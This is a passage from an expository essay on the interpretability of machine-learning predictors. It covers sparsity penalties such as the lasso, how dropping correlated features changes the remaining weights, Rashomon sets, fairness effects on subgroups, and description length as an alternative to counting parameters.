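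So the sparse weights gave a better map than the unpenalised ones, but a worse map than a set of weights with hardly any zeros. Haufe and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases where most of the channels that carry the signal get a weight of zero. If a feature is missing from a sparse formula, a judge can conclude that the formula doesn't use it, but not that it is unrelated to the target.

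None of this would matter if features were uncorrelated and shared a common scale, because the weights would then be proportional to the covariances. Haufe and colleagues say that features in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and floor area and number of bathrooms are correlated too.

### One line, four datasets

Even with a single feature and no suppressors, the fitted formula leaves a lot out. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a famous set of examples that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Anscombe constructed four datasets of eleven points each, and fitting a straight line to any of them gives almost exactly the same result:

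> y = 3 + 0.5x

The means, standard deviations and correlations are also nearly identical, but the plots look very different. In the first, the points scatter around the line, and 0.5 is a fair summary of the trend. In the second, they lie on a smooth curve that rises and then starts to fall, so the line will be badly wrong for larger values of x. In the third, ten points lie on a straight line with a slope of about 0.35, and one point far above it raises the fitted slope to 0.5. In the fourth, ten points share the same value of x, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. If someone had mistyped that point, the 0.5 would mean nothing.

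Leblanc concludes that a fitted predictor alone is a poor guide both to the relationship between the variables and to the role of each parameter. The first claim is clearly right, but the second depends on what "role" means. In all four cases, the 0.5 adds half a unit to the predictor's output for each unit of x. The cases differ in how well the data support that value. If transparency required knowing how strong this support is, no predictor could be transparent by the definition Leblanc shares with Germain, because the judge would always need something besides the predictor. It seems better to keep the definition and accept that a judge can understand a formula completely without knowing whether to believe it.

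### Explanation tools as a supplement

Leblanc lists other facts that a predictor doesn't display, including which training examples influenced it most, how important its features are relative to one another, and how a case would have to change to get a different prediction. With the house formula, a judge can work out the necessary change by hand. She needs the ranges of the features to judge their relative importance, and the training data to find the influential examples, as with Anscombe's fourth dataset.

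Explanation tools can calculate such things, and Leblanc argues that they work better on a predictor that people can already read. A user faced with a black box has to trust the tool or check it against another tool that is no easier to verify. If the predictor is readable, she can compare the explanation with the formula. When a tool reports that roof age mattered most to a prediction, for example, she can look up how it mattered. If the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it misunderstand each other, they can both refer to the formula. The tool also has less to simplify because the predictor is already simple.

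Leblanc cites one empirical finding in support of parsimony. He reports that Markus and colleagues (2023) compared tools that measure the importance of features and found that the tools' results differed less when there were fewer features. He calls this only a possible first step towards showing that more interpretable predictors lead to fewer misunderstandings. Part of the effect might be arithmetic, since two features can be ranked in only two ways and ten features in over three million.

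The disagreement persists for small predictors. Leblanc cites the same work for important discrepancies on small tasks with a simple sparse linear predictor. He singles out two tools, one that shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get, and one that retrains the predictor without the feature.

The vet's formula shows that these measures can disagree even with only two features. Suppose that the weights of cats and carriers are independent and each have a variance of 1. If we shuffle the carriers' weights, the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. If we drop the carrier's weight and retrain on the scale reading alone, the error rises only to 0.5, because retraining adjusts the formula to work without the carrier's weight. A third measure, the correlation between the carrier's weight and the cat's, is 0. All three numbers are correct, but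 they measure different things about the carrier, and a judge who knows the formula can tell what each one measures.

### Why linear and additive predictors are readable

Räz asks what makes some kinds of predictor easy to grasp, and finds four properties in linear models. They have a simple geometrical shape, a flat plane or its equivalent in more dimensions. Their weights translate directly into behaviour. The contributions of the features add up without interactions. Finally, the same change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the formula behaves around one house knows how it behaves around all of them.

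A decision tree has almost none of this. The judge can't infer how a tree treats old roofs in large houses from how it treats them in small ones. She has to start from the whole tree, see how it divides the cases, and then look at the output for each group. Räz concludes that people grasp linear models and trees in different ways, and that no single property of the function accounts for both.

*Generalized additive models* give up one of the advantages of linear models and keep another. They replace each weight with a curve:

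> output = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The effect of one more year of roof age can now depend on how old the roof already is, but it still doesn't depend on the floor area. The judge can therefore see from the form of the equation that the features don't interact, and then look at a plot of each curve separately. She no longer needs the checklist's search through other terms, but the feature's range matters more because no single number describes the feature's effect everywhere.

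Räz identifies four things that affect how interpretable a predictor is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of a single feature may be, and how many features interact and how intricately. The first two are close to the counts of features and parameters, but the last two are separate from those counts and can be traded against each other. An additive model allows complicated curves but no interactions, while a small tree may combine several features and stay readable because each step is a yes-or-no test. Räz doubts that all four could form a single consistent score. He accepts Lipton's point that people can no longer follow linear models with very many features, but treats this as a gradual loss that affects every kind of model.

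### The pneumonia model

A well-known medical case allows a rough test of whether having readable parts matters more than having few parts. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a predictor rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived.

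Another method in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a 2017 talk at the AAAS, an American scientific society, Caruana recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk, so hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

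The network had presumably learned the same thing. The team could have corrected it for asthma, but decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received better care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also picked up the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing the weight on asthma.

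About two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. They chose the ten pairs from 1,035 possible pairs and displayed them as heat maps. Each curve was an average over 100 rounds of training, so the model had far more than 56 fitted parameters. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

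The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and his co-authors could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that early and aggressive treatment was the cause there too.

The model's graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, so the flat stretch shouldn't be read as a medical finding. The dataset used 0 for any value that was normal or unmeasured, which applied to 91% of patients. The meaning of the asthma term depends on what stays fixed, because another feature counts the patient's other diseases. If that count includes asthma, holding it fixed means the term compares a patient with asthma to a patient who has some other disease instead, and deleting the term doesn't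 remove everything the model does with asthma.

In actual use, Caruana and colleagues would add information to each graph so that readers don't have to rely on the curve alone. They would include a histogram showing how many patients had each value, several measures of the term's importance, and links to pages explaining what the feature means and what range is normal. The predictor doesn't contain most of this information. The measures of importance are the kind of supplement Leblanc has in mind.

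The case also shows why the two questions need separate answers. The asthma term clearly lowers the predicted risk in the model. Whether it is right about the world depends on what the model is used for. It is correct about patients who receive the usual care, but dangerously wrong about what would happen to asthmatics if a hospital sent them home. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. He adds that learning such patterns gives a model high accuracy on test data, so testing it on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem.

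Being able to read each term separately seems to matter more here than having few terms. Fifty-six terms are far more than anyone can keep in mind at once, but people still found the dangerous one because they could examine it without the other 55. With a sparser model, they might have missed the danger. If training had dropped asthma to reduce the number of terms, the model would have rated asthmatics by their other features, and nobody reading it would have had a reason to ask about them.

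The test is weaker than it looks, though. Caruana already knew about asthma from the 1990s, so the additive model's readers found a problem they were looking for. Asthma is also an unusually easy case because the result seems odd even without medical training, whereas the results for chronic lung disease and chest pain still needed further investigation. The original discovery came from a rule that was both readable and short. The additive model was compared with a neural network that was neither readable nor small, so the comparison can't separate the effects of readability and size.

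The number of terms also affects how much a judge has to read before she finds a bad one. Caruana and colleagues would show users every term of a model with fewer than 100 terms. They also trained a model with thousands of attributes to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they describe it as intelligible. Any single term a doctor looks at may well be intelligible, but it is much less likely that a doctor would look through thousands of graphs and notice the wrong one.

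## How removing features changes the ones that remain

The obvious way to simplify a predictor with thousands of terms is to delete most of them. People usually do this with a training method that favors weights of zero, and seldom by picking the terms by hand. The method then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing terms.

### Two ways to force weights to zero

*Best-subset selection* limits the L0 count directly. For a linear formula with weights w, it solves

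> minimise the average squared error, subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k

The simplest method is to fit the weights for every set of k features and keep the set with the smallest error. With 30 features and k = 5, there are 142,506 sets, which a laptop can get through quickly. With 100 features and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion. *Validation-Free Sparse Learning* (van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma, 2025) notes that a penalty on the L0 count makes training NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable in every case as the number of features grows.

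The *lasso*, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, replaces the count with the sum of the absolute weights:

> minimise ½ × average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of weight. A computer can find the weights by adjusting them gradually, without comparing sets of features one by one.

It is easiest to see why the lasso gives exact zeros when the features are uncorrelated and standardised (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), because each weight then has its own separate problem. Let b be the weight that training would choose without a penalty, and suppose b is positive. The lasso minimises ½(w − b)² + λw for w of zero or more. Starting from w = 0, a small increase in w reduces the first part at a rate of b and raises the second at a rate of λ. If b is smaller than λ, the increase isn't worth its price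 and w stays at exactly 0. If b is larger, w grows until the gain, b − w, has fallen to λ. Negative weights work the same way, so

> lasso weight = b − λ if b > λ, b + λ if b < −λ, and 0 otherwise

Here are the results for four features with unpenalised weights of 3, 1.5, −0.4 and 0.2. The last row shows *ridge regression*, which penalises squared weights and never sets a weight to exactly zero.

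| Method | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Best subset, k = 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, penalty ½ × 0.5 × w² | 2 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.13 |

The lasso and best-subset selection keep the same two features here, but the lasso also takes 0.5 off each weight, leaving 2.5 and 1 instead of 3 and 1.5. A judge who reads the 2.5 as the first feature's effect in the data underestimates that effect. She also overestimates it relative to the second feature's, since the first weight is now two and a half times the second instead of twice. Retraining the retained features without a penalty can correct this, as can using a penalty that leaves large weights alone. Yüzbaşı (2026), in *The Lambert Penalty*, proposes one that removes weights up to λ, shrinks those between λ and about 2.72λ, and leaves larger ones unchanged.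 With λ = 0.5, it would keep the 3 and the 1.5 as they are and shrink a weight of 1 to 0.69, whereas the lasso would shrink it to 0.5.

All these penalties apply equally to a unit of weight on any feature, which is why van Cutsem and colleagues rescale the features first. Without rescaling, the lasso would penalise floor area very little if it were measured in square centimetres and enormously if it were measured in square kilometres, so the choice of unit could determine whether floor area stays in the house formula.

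The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which holds back parts of the data in turn and picks the λ whose model predicts them best. Van Cutsem and his co-authors object that this tends to pick too small a λ, which leaves irrelevant features in. They propose setting λ by what would happen if the output were pure noise, in which case every retained feature would be a mistake. They aim to identify the right features, and a λ that does this well may be too large for the best predictions.

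### How much harder training becomes

Leblanc argues that constraints of this kind make training harder, citing decision trees as evidence. CART, the standard method for building them, dates from 1984, and he still considers it state of the art.

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues partly supports him. Trees from a 2022 version of GOSDT, the optimal tree search, were considerably smaller than ordinary ones, but they took about a hundred times as long to train and were slightly less accurate on new cases. The lasso was among the fastest methods. It avoids the hard problem by penalising the size of the weights instead of counting them. There is no direct equivalent of this for the number of leaves in a tree.

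More recent solvers save time by giving up the guarantee of an optimal tree. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search thoroughly for the tests near the top of a tree and choose those near the leaves greedily, as CART does. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal search and produces trees that are almost as good. For medical-style scores with small whole-number points, *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) finds a collection of good scores within minutes. Yüzbaşı's software fits sparse linear formulas with 500 candidate features and 250 training cases. It checks that small adjustments wouldn't improve the result, but it can't prove that no better formula exists.

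Leblanc's point therefore holds best for someone who wants proof that no smaller predictor would do as well. Finding a good small predictor has become much easier than getting such proof.

### The remaining weights take over

Uncorrelated features made the lasso example simple. When features are correlated, removing one changes what the others have to do. Suppose that

> y = 2x₁ − x₂

where both features are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8. Someone drops x₁, perhaps because it is expensive to measure, and retrains with x₂ alone. Since x₂ partly predicts x₁, one can split x₁ into 0.8x₂ and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with x₂:

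> y = 2(0.8x₂ + r) − x₂ = 0.6x₂ + 2r

The retrained formula is 0.6x₂. The weight on x₂ has changed sign, from −1 to 0.6, although the data are the same. The original weight was the change in the prediction per unit of x₂ among cases with equal x₁. The new weight also reflects differences in x₁, because cases with a high x₂ usually have a high x₁.

The general rule for a formula that least squares fits to the same data is

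> new weight of a retained feature = old weight + (weight of the dropped feature) × (slope of the retained feature when the retained features predict the dropped one)

If training drops several features, each dropped feature adds its own product to the retained feature's weight. In the house formula, if older roofs go with smaller houses as before, dropping floor area changes the weight on roof age from −3 to −3 + 2 × (−1) = −5. The weight stays the same only if the retained feature doesn't help predict the dropped one.

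The lasso combines this effect with its own shrinkage. For y = 2x₁ − x₂ and λ between 0.2 and 1.2, it keeps only x₁. Removing x₂ lowers the weight on x₁ from 2 to 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the penalty then subtracts λ. With λ = 0.2, the formula is 1 × x₁, and a judge can't tell from the 1 how much of the reduction comes from removing x₂ and how much from the penalty.

Lipton's example of this problem is flu vaccination. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weakened immune system. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

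| Group | Vaccinated | Flu if vaccinated | Flu if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 younger people | 200 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 older people | 800 | 8% | 12% |
| All 2,000 people | 1,000 | 6.6% | 4.0% |

Vaccinated people have a lower risk of flu in both age groups, but most of them are old, and old people get flu more often. A linear formula with both features gives vaccination a weight of −2.5 percentage points. Without age, the weight becomes +2.6. The shorter formula correctly predicts that a vaccinated person picked at random from these 2,000 people is more likely to get flu than an unvaccinated one. An insurer who knew only whether people were vaccinated could use it, but a patient who took it as advice would skip the vaccine.

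Real data can produce the same effect when a measurement is missing. Colen, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors*, predicted how many children in coastal Virginia would seek care for asthma each day, using air pollution, weather and neighbourhood conditions. They left out ozone because local monitors didn't record it in winter. In their linear model, a rise in temperature from its 25th to its 75th percentile multiplied the predicted visits by 1.23. When they added ozone and refitted the model to only the days with ozone readings, ozone raised the predicted risk and the risk associated with temperature fell. Heat helps ozone to form, so temperature had probably been standing in for it. However, the second fit also excluded winter, which may account for some of the change.

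Adding terms to a model can also change the estimated effects of the existing ones. In the linear model, more sulphur dioxide was associated with 10% fewer visits, which contradicts earlier research on the gas. When squares and products of the features were added, the effect shrank to 1%. Colen and colleagues suspect that the first result was spurious and that the products accounted for it. But the effect reappeared in a neural network, at 17% fewer visits, and they don't know why.

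### Choosing between near-duplicates

When features are highly correlated, which ones survive is also a matter of luck. Suppose a dataset has two measurements of each house's floor area, one from the estate agent and one from the tax office, with a correlation of 0.99. A strong enough lasso penalty will keep only the one that tracks prices slightly better in this sample. If neither source is really better, a new sample of houses would reverse the choice about half the time. A judge who saw only the tax office's figure in the formula might wrongly conclude that the tax office measures more carefully.

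In Yüzbaşı's simulations, correlation between features harmed the fitted weights much more than the predictions. Ten of 500 features affected the output, neighbouring features had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the predictable part of the output had four times the variance of the noise. The error in the weights was measured as their squared distance from the true weights, on a scale where setting every weight to zero scores 1. With the Lambert penalty, this error was 0.012 when the features were uncorrelated and 0.85 when the correlation was 0.9. Even with that correlation, the formula captured about 94% of the predictable variance, because errors in the weights of correlated features largely cancel out. A score for picking the right features, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

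The *elastic net*, another method in the same simulation, combines the lasso's penalty with ridge regression's. Its squared distance from the true weights was only 0.31, and its predictions were slightly better too. The ridge part tends to divide weight between two near-duplicate features rather than put it all on one. The formula then has more features than necessary but is less likely to change with the next sample.

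A simple check for instability is to retrain on many random halves of the data and record how often each feature survives. In the example of the two floor areas, one or the other would survive every time, but each would survive in only about half the runs, so both would look weak when counted separately. The two measurements have to be counted together for the check to show that floor area belongs in the formula.

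Murdoch and colleagues extend their condition for reading sparse weights to every part of a model, arguing that nobody should interpret a part that is sensitive to reasonable changes in the data or the model. The rule suits their purpose, since they define interpretable machine learning as extracting knowledge about relationships in the world. They also warn that even stable weights generally describe relationships that aren't causal, and suggest using them to choose what to test by experiment. The rule is too strict for someone judging a formula that a bank already uses, because that formula works the same way whatever another sample would have produced.

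### Many predictors with the same accuracy

Near-duplicates are an extreme case of something common. For a given model class, the *Rashomon set* contains every predictor that is almost as accurate as the best one:

> Rashomon set = all predictors f in the class with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to ignore. The name goes back to Breiman (2001), who in *Statistical Modeling* borrowed it from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

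Take y = x₁ + x₂ with two standardised features that have a correlation of 0.95. The following formulas differ a lot in how they use the features but little in how much of the variance of y they explain:

| Formula | Weight on x₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | Positive | 100% |
| 1.95x₁ | Zero | 97.5% |
| 1.95x₂ | Positive | 97.5% |
| 2.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ | Negative | 96.3% |

If real data contained enough noise to hide a difference of four percentage points, nobody could choose among these formulas by accuracy. A judge who sees only 1.95x₁ therefore can't conclude that x₂ is unrelated to y or that a good predictor needs x₁. She can't even conclude from the last formula that y falls as x₂ rises when x₁ stays the same, because in the first formula y rises. Each conclusion would be a claim about the world or about every good predictor, and the rest of the Rashomon set contradicts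 it.

Even if many other formulas would have served as well, a reader's conclusions about the formula 1.95x₁ aren't affected. It adds 1.95 for each unit of x₁, ignores x₂, and gives the same output to any two people with the same x₁. An applicant who wants to know why this formula led to her rejection needs to know about x₁.

An applicant might reasonably object to the choice of formula. Suppose one lender approves everyone whose 1.95x₁ is above average and another does the same with 1.95x₂. The formulas are equally accurate, but if the two features are jointly normal, the lenders disagree about one applicant in ten. A few cases in the training sample may have determined which formula was chosen, and that choice decided the outcome for those applicants. A large Rashomon set (the set of formulas with nearly the same accuracy) also lets the lender look for a formula with sensible signs or features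 that applicants can change, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What a shorter formula costs in accuracy

Colen and colleagues measured accuracy at many different lengths. They started with a library of 83 terms, made up of the features, their squares and products, and indicators for the weekday and month. Their algorithm repeatedly fitted the weights and deleted the terms whose weights fell below a threshold, and they tried 25 thresholds. Formulas with fewer than ten terms did worse than an ordinary linear model. Accuracy improved as the number of terms grew, but beyond about 40 terms the gains became small. They settled on a formula with about 45 terms and compared it with the linear model and a neural network, using areas that they had left out of training:

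| Model | Parameters | Variance explained | Average error, visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 28 | 27% | 2.9 |
| Sparse formula | About 45 | 40% | 2.6 |
| Neural network | 73,000 | 65% | 2.0 |

Colen and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 40% and 65% to the library, whose squares and products can't reproduce everything the network does. Sparsity explains little of it, because the accuracy of the formulas had almost levelled off by 40 terms, and putting all 83 back would have barely improved it. Parsimony doesn't explain the gap either, because all three models use essentially the same measurements.

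Billa and colleagues find no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the lasso and ordinary linear regression across 137 regression datasets, although the lasso kept fewer non-zero weights. They tuned each method for accuracy, so wherever deleting features would have reduced accuracy, the lasso could use a small λ and delete few. Their result shows that one can often remove some weights without losing accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose under a fixed limit of, say, five features.

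Billa and colleagues report one case in which a preference for small formulas seems to have hurt performance. *Symbolic regression*, which searches for a short equation using any mix of operations, was one of the two most accurate regression methods overall, but it did less well relative to the others on larger datasets. Its equations stayed very small even when there was enough data to support more detail, and extra training time didn't help. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's criterion for choosing among equations penalises complexity too heavily. In another test, they trained the methods on part of the range of outputs and tested them on the rest. The lasso held up comparatively well, while decision trees and a lasso with polynomial terms fell in the rankings.

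Using few features also doesn't help if training picks them from the wrong pool. *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for predicting survival in patients with 18 kinds of cancer. Each dataset had 5 to 11 clinical features, such as age and tumour stage, and 80,000 to 103,000 molecular ones. The study scored methods by the C-index, which is roughly the chance that a method correctly picks which of two patients will die first, so guessing scores 0.5.

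The lasso, choosing from all the features, kept 16 on average, almost none of them clinical, and scored 0.546. A standard survival model with only the clinical features, eight on average, scored 0.618. The best method, a kind of random forest that takes account of the different types of data, scored 0.620, which is not significantly better than the clinical model. The lasso penalises every feature equally, so it can pass over the few useful clinical features in favour of some of the tens of thousands of molecular ones that appear predictive by chance. A variant that allows a different penalty for each type of data kept only seven features, five of them clinical, and scored 0.578. Herrmann and colleagues caution that results varied widely between cancers.

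*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) explains why a simple predictor can often match a complicated one. The argument depends on what fraction of a model class falls in the Rashomon set, the set of predictors that are accurate enough. Suppose that this fraction is 1% in a large, complicated class, and that a simpler class consists of 1,000 predictors scattered evenly through the large one. The chance that none of the 1,000 is accurate enough is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. We can therefore expect, before searching, that at least one simple predictor is almost certainly accurate enough.

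The argument requires that the Rashomon set be large and that the simple predictors be spread widely enough through the larger class for some of them to fall in the set. If every accurate predictor needs an interaction among five features, a class without interactions will contain no accurate predictor, however large it is. Measuring the set directly is seldom practical for a large class. Semenova and her co-authors suggest checking instead whether different training algorithms reach similar accuracy, as they tend to when the set is large. Similar accuracy is a reason to look for a simpler predictor, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

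By this test, the asthma data are a poor candidate, since the neural network explained more than twice as much variance as the linear model. The 79 classification datasets in the benchmark by Billa and colleagues look more promising, because most of the methods had similar distributions of scores. But a method that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, and the gap between the best and worst methods on a single dataset could be substantial. Anyone relying on the argument therefore has to make the comparison on their own data.

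### What removal does to groups of people

An average loss of accuracy of half a percentage point may mean a slightly worse prediction for everyone or a much worse one for a few people. Suppose a rare condition affects 1% of patients and raises their risk of death by 20 percentage points. Another feature applies to half of all patients and raises their risk by five points. Both are independent of everything else in the formula. Dropping a yes-or-no feature increases the average squared error by

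> share of people who have it × share who don't × effect²

Suppose a rare condition affects 1% of patients and adds 20 points to their risk, while an unrelated common feature affects half of patients and adds 5 points. Dropping the rare condition from the formula increases the mean squared error by 0.01 × 0.99 × 20² ≈ 4.0, and dropping the common feature increases it by 0.5 × 0.5 × 5² ≈ 6.3. A training procedure that can keep only one of them therefore keeps the common feature. The formula then underestimates the risk of every patient with the rare condition by nearly 20 points, whereas dropping the common feature would have produced an error of 2.5 points for everyone. The lasso makes the same choice, because standardising a rare feature shrinks its weight.

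In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy Are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several algorithms for training additive models on real and simulated data. They concluded that models relying on only a few features can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare subgroups. They considered tree-based additive models the most trustworthy because these best balanced sparsity, accuracy and faithfulness to the patterns in the data. All the models they compared can be read as one curve per feature, but that doesn't protect a small group whose feature is missing.

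Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) prove a more general result in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In their setting, an institution ranks applicants by predicted success and admits them from the top. Given all the features, group membership adds no information about success. Members of the disadvantaged group tend to have less favourable features. A simple predictor lumps together applicants who differ in some feature and gives them all the average prediction. For every such predictor, there is a more complex one that is both more accurate in whom it admits and more favourable to the disadvantaged group.

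An example with invented numbers shows how adding a distinction to a simple predictor can give a college both better students and more students from a disadvantaged group. The college has 200 applicants who passed an exam, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. Those who also took a preparatory course have a 90% chance of success, and the others 50%. In the advantaged group 80 took the course, and in the disadvantaged group 20 did. The simple predictor does not use the course and gives all 200 a 70% chance. If the college picks 100 of them at random, about 50 will be disadvantaged. A more detailed predictor moves the 20 advantaged applicants who did not take the course to a lower category. The remaining 180 have an average chance of 72%, and if the college picks 100 of them at random, about 56 will be disadvantaged.

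Not every added feature makes a predictor fairer. If the college used the course for everyone, it would fill its 100 places with the 80 advantaged and 20 disadvantaged applicants who took it. By the theorem, some more complex predictor does better on both measures, but the one in this example uses group membership to decide whom to move down, which the law may forbid.

The second part of their result is that dropping the course from the predictor gives a college that cares only about success a reason to count membership of the disadvantaged group against an applicant. When the college knows who took the course, it has no reason to ask which group an applicant belongs to. Without the course, group membership becomes informative, because advantaged applicants in the category succeed 82% of the time and disadvantaged ones 58%. The college then has a reason to penalize even the 20 disadvantaged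 applicants who took the course. This is another example of the takeover of weights, because if group membership is among the features, its weight goes from zero to negative as soon as the course is dropped in training.

Institutions often respond by deleting the sensitive feature as well. Leblanc points out that this isn't enough to make a predictor fair, because other features can contain the same information through relationships that may be numerous and unknown. The formula for dropped features shows what happens in a simple case. Suppose a lender's past decisions follow

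> score = 5 × income − 4 × group

with everything standardised and a correlation of −0.5 between income and membership of the group. For each unit of group, the average score falls by 4 directly and by another 2.5 through income, or 6.5 in total. If the lender deletes the group feature and retrains, the weight on income rises from 5 to 7, and the average score still falls by 3.5. Of this, 2.5 reflects the original weight on income and the other 1 is there because income now partly stands in for group. With enough other features to identify the group almost perfectly, retraining would restore nearly the whole 6.5.

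Deleting the feature can even hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an employer predicts job performance as 3 × test score + 2 × group, again with a correlation of −0.5. Members of the group score lower on the test, perhaps because they had less coaching, but they do better in the job than others with the same scores. With the group feature, the average prediction rises by 0.5 per unit of group. Without it, the weight on the test score drops to 2 and the average prediction falls by 1 per unit of group. The shorter formula looks neutral and gives a judge no reason to suspect that a correction is missing.

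In both examples, a judge can understand the whole remaining formula and still not know how it treats the group. Leblanc notes that people can see exactly how a readable predictor uses the harmless-looking features, but that this can't certify its fairness, which they mostly have to demonstrate statistically. To do so, the lender or employer has to compare predictions for members of the group with those for everyone else, so it needs a record of who belongs to the group even if the predictor never uses it.

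## Why a predictor with few parameters can still be hard to understand

Anyone who keeps deleting parameters from a formula eventually gets down to one, and one is enough to reproduce any dataset. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, does it with this function:

> f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

The function uses one feature, the input x, which is a position in a list of data points (0, 1, 2 and so on). The whole number τ, chosen in advance, sets the accuracy. The only parameter to fit is α, a number between 0 and 1, so the function has an L0 count of one. Boué chooses values of α that make the outputs form drawings of animals, a recording of a man's voice saying "Hello world", and small colour pictures of aeroplanes and frogs, each a list of 3,072 numbers. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) had described a similar equation by Steven Piantadosi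 of the University of Rochester, who used it to fit a scatterplot of an elephant.

### How one number stores a dataset

A decimal example shows how a single parameter, α, can store a whole dataset. Joining the decimal digits of 0.27, 0.85 and 0.41 gives α = 0.278541, which is close to the first value. Multiplying α by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.8541, which is close to the second value. Repeating this step leaves 0.41, the third value. A longer dataset requires more digits in α but no additional parameters.

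Boué works in binary, where multiplying by 2 moves every digit one place to the left. If each value takes eight binary digits (τ = 8), multiplying by 2^(8x) and dropping the whole part brings the value at position x to the front. This version reproduces every value to within 1/256, but dropping the whole part makes the function jump. The sine avoids these jumps because it repeats after every full turn, so whole turns have no effect. Boué converts each value into a fraction of a turn, joins the digits of those fractions, and uses sin² to convert them back. The conversion raises the largest possible error to about 0.025.

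For 100 points at eight bits each, α needs 100 × 8 = 800 binary digits, or about 241 decimal digits. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for six points.

Fitting the data this way does not help the function predict new points. Boué stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in the parameter α, using about 230 decimal digits, and the function's outputs were random from the 96th day on.

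A judge who saw only the formula and 241 digits would probably have no idea what the function did. She would understand it completely once someone explained that it looks up its answers, each stored in a block of eight binary digits. But she would then in effect be reading 100 parameters packed into one, and she could infer nothing about the last output from the first 99.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

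The parameter count went wrong because it ignores precision. It treats an α with 241 digits and a weight of −3 as one parameter each. Boué suggests replacing the parameter count with *description length*. In its simplest form, this is

> description length = bits needed to write down the predictor + bits needed to correct its errors on the data

Under the *minimum description length principle*, the best predictor is the one that needs the fewest bits in total for its parameters and the corrections to its predictions. Boué's function saves nothing, because α takes 800 bits, the same as listing the 100 values at eight bits each. Now suppose the points lie so close to a straight line that two bits are enough to correct each prediction. With 16 bits each for the slope and the intercept, the total is 32 + 200 = 232 bits. That is far less than 800, although the line has twice as many parameters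 as Boué's function.

A more refined version measures the complexity of a whole model class. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes this complexity as roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions the class contains, since a class with more of them can fit more patterns. A second parameter setting that fits the same patterns as the first adds little to the complexity. Similarly, we can count the datasets that Boué's simpler, binary version can reproduce. For 100 points at eight bits each, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ such datasets, which gives a base-2 logarithm of 800.

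A network can also be trained to have a short description. In one comparison in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the encoding of a network trained this way was about a third as long as the encodings of networks trained with a penalty on the absolute or squared weights.

A predictor with a short description can still be hard to understand. Deleting the feature names from the house formula makes it shorter but harder to understand. Or suppose a lender multiplies the application number by 7,919, divides by 1,009, and approves the loan if the remainder is odd. The rule's two constants take only 23 bits, and anyone can apply it with a calculator, but nobody can tell which applications it will approve just by looking at them.

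The length of a predictor's description also depends on the language used. The same predictor may take a long description as a tree but a short one in English, and interactions can make that difference very large.

### Ten switches and one light

*Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on models that relate features to brain activity, objects that counting free parameters treats a linear and a nonlinear model with the same number of parameters as equally complex, even though the nonlinear one can often express much more. The count doesn't capture how the parameters combine.

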